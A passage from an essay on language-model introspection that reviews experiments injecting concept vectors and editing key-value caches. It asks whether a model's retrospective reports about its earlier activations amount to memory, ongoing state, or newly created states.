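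So when models explicitly recognise a prefill, they may largely be noticing its style, which an outside reader could also do. Lindsey's test is less open to this explanation because a single word like "bread" has almost no style. But models may not use the same method on a paragraph as on a word.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model's claims about authorship can depend on unrelated factors. Some models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful sessions, a bias that would inflate an apology rate. Hidden formatting tags in the transcripts also changed the answers.

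Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prefill goes against a model's preferences, an internal "BUT" appears. This shows that the model registers a conflict between the prefilled text and what it would prefer to say. Nobody injected this momentary state, and it doesn't depend on asking the model whether it meant what it said.

The most straightforward interpretation of the "BUT" is that the model is preparing to change direction, as a writer might halfway through a one-sided argument of their own. This does not amount to recognising that someone else wrote the text, and it matches the tendency to return to the usual answer better than it matches explicit recognition. One could test this by putting the same words in the user's turn, or in the mouth of a character in a story. If "BUT" still appears, it is a reaction to what the text says and has little to do with who wrote it.

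### The reasons a model invents

When Opus 4.1 accepts a prefilled word after an injection, it also makes up a reason why the word came to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the reason is plausible enough that the model states it confidently. In the other, where the word is "bread", the model recognises that its reason is bizarre and backs away from its claim to have meant the word. The real cause was the injected vector, which the conversation never mentions, so any explanation based on the line the model was given has to be made up.

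The retreat suggests that both of Lindsey's routes may be at work in the same reply. The first verdict, that the model meant to say "bread", depends on the injection's changes to the model's activations. The second, that it didn't, seems to come from rereading the line and seeing that the explanation makes little sense.

Lindsey's scoring mostly hides such disagreements. He doesn't count a reply as an apology if the model first claims the word and later disowns it, and the 20-token limit will often cut a reply off before the model can disown the word. The apology rate therefore reflects the model's first reaction. That is probably the better measure of what the injection does, but it understates how often the model would eventually disown the word.

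People invent reasons too. Dehaene and colleagues mention choice blindness, which Johansson and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

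The comparison works well for the invented reasons but less well for the acceptance. The people in the experiment accepted the wrong photograph although nobody had tampered with their memory of choosing. Opus 4.1 usually rejects the wrong word, but accepts it more often when researchers alter what it computed beforehand. A better human parallel would be someone who received the wrong photograph after an experimenter had also changed their memory of the choice. If they said "Yes, that's the one I picked," they would be honestly reporting what they remember, even if they made up their reasons on the spot.

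An invented reason is therefore weak evidence that the acceptance is also invented. The model could use its earlier activations to judge whether "bread" was expected, but when it has to say why, it might have only the text and its general knowledge of how people explain themselves to rely on.

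## Does a judgment about an earlier activation reach a past state or a stored record?

Suppose a user asks a model on Monday which word comes to mind when it reads a certain line, and on Tuesday asks whether it had any other words in mind. Overnight, the company running the model may have deleted the key-value cache to free up memory. If so, its software runs the model again over the text of Monday's conversation, which is all that has survived, and gets the same keys and values apart from rounding differences. The model can use them when it answers, but the computer produced them only seconds earlier.

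It is unclear whether such an answer is about Monday's state in the way a memory would be. The same doubt applies to any retrospective report, including a model's claim that it never meant to say "bread" and its detection of an injection that Lederman and Mahowald stopped before it replied.

### Why ordinary conversations can't settle it

With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same cache. Chance enters only when the program picks a token, which then becomes part of the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache and the next token together determine all the computation that follows, and so calls the cache an exact internal state of the system.

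In a summary of *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say that the cache works as a persistent hidden state within a conversation, contrary to the common belief that language models keep no state from one token to the next.

But because the text fixes the cache, an experimenter who sees only the conversation can't easily tell whether a retrospective report came from consulting an earlier prediction or from working out the answer again. These are Lindsey's two routes, and if both work well, they lead to the same report. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the cache so that it no longer matches the text.

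### Changing the cache but not the text

A toy model might have a single number at each layer and position. When it processes the word "crookedly", its activation at some layer is 2. The next layer multiplies this by 3 and stores the result, 6, in the cache. Later the user asks a question, and attention at the end of the question reads the 6.

Now a researcher adds 5 to the activation while the model is processing "crookedly", and adds nothing afterwards. The activation becomes 7 and the stored value becomes 21. At the end of the question, attention reads 21 instead of 6, although the text is the same. If the model answers differently, the difference must have come through the cache.

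If the researcher then deletes the cache and reruns the model on the text, the activation is 2 and the stored value is 6, because the extra 5 was never in the text.

Deleting only the entry for "crookedly" would leave some of the injection's effect in the cache. Suppose the next position stores half the value at "crookedly" plus 1. With the injection, it stores 11.5 instead of 4, and the 11.5 stays in the cache until the software recomputes that position too.

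Information can outlast its source in this way without any injection. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes a record that sets a duration of 12 hours, followed by one that changes the number to 18 and refers back to the first for the unit. Software can hide the outdated record from attention. But the model processed the later tokens while that record was visible, so their cached states may still carry information from it.

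In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to work under these conditions. The models reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one, after which they cannot attend to the block itself. The summary's keys and values are computed while the block is still visible. When the researchers recomputed them without the block, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points. The researchers could also recover information from the original keys and values that was not in the summary's text.

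A cache can therefore hold results of earlier reasoning that the remaining text no longer implies, and a model can use them. But Kontonis and colleagues' models used these results to solve problems, which is a different task from reporting on earlier reasoning.

### Asking about a concept after removing it

*Latent Introspection* uses an edited cache to test self-reports. Its main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. In the first turn, a user explains that researchers can inject thoughts, and the researchers write the model's reply as an empty pair of brackets. While the model processes this turn, they add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. They then remove the vector and ask in a second message whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. They begin its answer with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

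With no further information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%, averaged over nine concepts. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explains how the cache carries information forward and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Several controls count against a general push towards "yes". On questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Across 16 of the prompts, random vectors of the same length raised it by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. But on questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it changed more than on the question about injected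 thoughts. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model's uncertainty about the answer.

The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked which one they had injected. They measured, in bits, how much the model's choice revealed about the right answer. Perfect accuracy on nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The informative document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing the nine concepts to between four and five instead of six.

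The answer is a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to say the concept's name can't produce it. But results varied widely between concepts. With the informative document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept, but also 43% on average across all nine injected concepts. The result for "love" is more impressive, at 39% when injected and 5% on average. "Bread" did no better than chance, and the model favoured "death" less when it was the right answer.

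The scores for concepts come from layer 62, where the signal was usually strongest, so they don't reflect what the model would have said. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the question about injected thoughts, "yes" began to emerge only around layer 48. It approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that later training may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, that such claims were already unlikely in its pretraining text, or that the model defaults to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They didn't test any of these explanations directly.

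### Vague and poetic questions

The informative document is accurate, but accuracy doesn't seem to explain why a prompt works. The researchers combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document, including none. They scored each combination by averaging how often the model was right with and without an injection, so chance was 50%. The accurate description scored between 42% and 70%. A false description, that the researchers had changed the model's weights, worked about as well, so the model probably can't tell what kind of intervention took place.

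A vague version, about only whether some concept seems particularly salient "right now", scored between 68% and 84%, and did best when the document was meaningless filler text. A poetic version, about whether anything is "echoing" or "reverberating", gave the highest score for identifying concepts, 1.66 bits, when combined with a textbook passage on the history of human introspection. Detection with that combined prompt, however, was at chance.

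These results weaken the case for introspection somewhat. If the injected concept still affects the model, the model can correctly say that something seems salient without recognising that anything happened earlier. The accurate question is harder to answer this way because it asks about the previous message.

In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel found that the model's answer also depends on where the prompt says the injection took place. With "cat" injected, the probability of "yes" was 53% when the informative prompt gave the right location and 22% when it wrongly said that the injection covered only the text between the brackets. This could mean that the prompt affects which part of the context the model draws on, but the comparison used only one concept, and small changes of wording had large effects throughout the experiments.

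The larger models also differ from each other. With the accurate description and the informative document, Qwen2.5-72B scored 89%. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75% to 38%, largely because the model then said "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection. So the cache can carry information about an earlier injection in all three models, but how much of it reaches the answer depends on the prompt in ways nobody understands well.

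### One token or one sentence

In those experiments, the vector was present throughout a long message. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) injected the vector only at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of DeepSeek-7B's 32 layers. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials and gave false alarms in 4 of 60. Fonseca Rivera then trained the model on 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others. It detected 95% of these at every injection strength, with no false alarms in 60 trials. It named 85% of them at the lowest strength but only 55% at the highest, partly because strong injections made it repeat "I detect".

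The model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, but that word doesn't reveal its verdict, because it was trained to start with "I" whether or not there had been an injection. It then continues with "detect" or "do not detect", and names the concept a few words later. The vector is gone by then, so both the verdict and the name must depend on what the model stored at the last token of the prompt. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents its own state as such, and results from a model trained for exactly this task reveal little about models without that training. Still, the keys and values from one token evidently preserve enough to identify many concepts.

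Llama 3.1 8B can often identify which of several sentences contained an injection if the injection was made in its first few layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* traces how this information reaches the end of the prompt. The researchers injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how this changed attention from the end of the prompt to each sentence. At layer 3, attention increased most towards the right sentence in all 32 heads, in every trial. In the last third of the layers, this was true of only 37% of heads on average, compared with 20% expected by chance.

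A large change to a key affects how well it matches almost any query, so the behaviour of the heads at layer 3 is not yet a judgment by the model. The answer forms over later layers, and when read with the logit lens it was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded as the later layers brought the activations back towards normal.

### Is the report a memory?

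A later report can therefore depend on an earlier activation in ways the text doesn't explain. We can understand what the report reaches in at least three ways. The earlier state may be over, leaving the cache as a trace of it, as in memory. The cached activation may still be affecting the model's computation, and so still be occurrent. Or the question may create a new state, which the model then reports.

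The case for memory begins with the fact that later tokens cannot change cached keys and values. In this respect, they resemble a stored record more than a thought someone is still having. If you are thinking about the bread in your kitchen and hear that it has gone mouldy, you will think of it differently. But a bread pattern cached at position 10 stays the same when "mouldy" arrives at position 50, so the model has to represent the mouldy bread at position 50 or later.

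Unlike human memories, cached keys and values don't fade. Dehaene and colleagues observe that all past tokens, no matter how distant, are "equally and jointly available" to attention, and they infer that a model's sense of time is probably very different from an animal's. But a model may not use every available token, and some models are designed to limit how far back attention can reach.

A transformer with unlimited attention also has no equivalent of the narrow window of the immediate past that is supposed to separate introspection from memory in people. It uses the same mechanism to attend to a token one position back or ten thousand back. If a report about the distant token is a memory, a report about the previous token seems to be one too.

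The overnight case is awkward for this view. A memory is normally caused by the event it is about, but Tuesday's cache was rebuilt from the text. On this view, Tuesday's answer would be a memory if the company had kept the cache but not if it rebuilt it, even though the model gives the same answer using the same numbers either way. This isn't absurd, since a perfect replica of a painting isn't the original, but it means that no one could tell from the model's behaviour whether it was remembering.

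### Is the earlier state still going on?

If occurrent states are active states, as Bartlett proposes, a cached activation could still be occurrent while attention is using it. The model draws on the cache for everything it does at the current position, including understanding the question it is answering. If all cached material counted as past, the model's present state would include only the computation for one token, which might be too little for even a simple thought like "the painting is crooked".

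The way software schedules the work gives this view some support. Software normally processes all the tokens of a prompt together, one layer at a time, so the activations at an early sentence and at the final question exist at the same moment. It could also process the sentence today and the question tomorrow and get the same numbers. It would be odd if the state at the sentence were occurrent on the first schedule and past on the second, when the model computes the same thing on both. One could reply that an occurrent state is by definition one happening at a particular time, so the schedule should matter even if it doesn't affect the model's answers.

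The result for the vague question in *Latent Introspection* also fits. That question asks what is salient "right now", after the vector has been removed, and the main model generally did better on it than on the accurate question about its previous message. The researchers suggest that what seems prominent now may be easier for a model to represent than what someone did to its activations. They also suggest another explanation, that talk of manipulating a model's internals triggers a trained denial.

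This view is weak because something can influence a process without being active. A recipe book affects what a cook does, but nothing is going on in it. Most cached entries also receive very little attention at any given token. At best, then, a cached activation is occurrent while attention uses it and stored the rest of the time, which is close to how we ordinarily think of retrieving a belief from memory.

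An experiment from animal psychology might show whether anything stays active between the earlier activation and the judgment. Animals, including humans, can learn to associate two stimuli without conscious access to them if the stimuli overlap in time. If a second or two separates the stimuli, learning requires conscious access, which Dehaene and colleagues connect with keeping a representation active across the gap. They proposed a similar test for Claude, and Lindsey suggested using sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the contents of the J-space impaired Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when there was no gap.

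A transformer can use information from an earlier position without keeping it active in between, because it can attend to that position directly. Claude might carry "violin" forward through the words in between, or it might store "violin" at the first position and retrieve it at the end. Removing the J-space contents only at the words in between would help distinguish these possibilities. If the predictions still got worse, Claude was probably carrying something forward.

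### Does the question create the state?

There is good evidence that something new happens when the user asks. In *Latent Introspection*, the signal for "yes" forms at the end of the question and depends heavily on the wording. The amount of injected text doesn't explain this, because the filler text gave the vector as many tokens to act on as the informative document did. Yet with the accurate description, only the informative document helped much. Martorell and Bianchi's ratings also tracked the state after their question more closely than the state before it.

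The new state must draw on the cached record, because the injection would make no difference if the state came from the text alone. Human remembering is also a new event that draws on a record, so this evidence is compatible with memory. The two views conflict only if the model reports the new state and nothing earlier.

A model asked about the previous message could easily describe its present state instead. For example, attention might copy a cached "truth" pattern to the end of the question, so that truth becomes active there and the model says it detects a thought about truth. The researchers accept that an injected representation may simply persist and affect the answer, and they don't claim that the model monitors its own states.

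The tests with several sentences make it less plausible that reactivation of the concept is the whole explanation. If the concept had merely become active again, the model could not tell which sentence it came from. Llama 3.1 8B often identifies the right sentence, so information about the position must also reach the answer. However, this evidence is limited to injections in the first few layers, and the model may just pick the sentence that stands out. A better test would inject "truth" into one message and "love" into another, remove both vectors, and ask the model which concept was in which message.

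### Records of states that never happened

Memory seems to fit these results best, as long as we allow that remembering involves a new state at the time of asking. Like a memory, a report that depends on the cache can be false. In Fonseca Rivera's study, the model was in the altered state at the earlier position, and its own layers computed the keys and values from that state. G. and Lindsey, however, swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", a request Llama had never processed in that conversation. Llama then disowned an answer it had just written, as a person might after someone had tampered with their memory.

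In one experiment in *Latent Introspection*, the researchers ran the first turn through a version of the model that further training had made misaligned, then gave the resulting cache to the original model. If the original model had detected this, it would have been reporting on a state that only the other version had been in. It probably didn't detect it, since the probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.8 points on questions about the intervention and by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer.

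A state can also occur without a record of it surviving. If a researcher injected a concept on Monday and the company rebuilt the cache overnight, the new cache would contain no sign of the injection. A model that would have answered "yes" on Monday when asked about the injection would then answer "no" on Tuesday, and would be wrong about a state it had been in.
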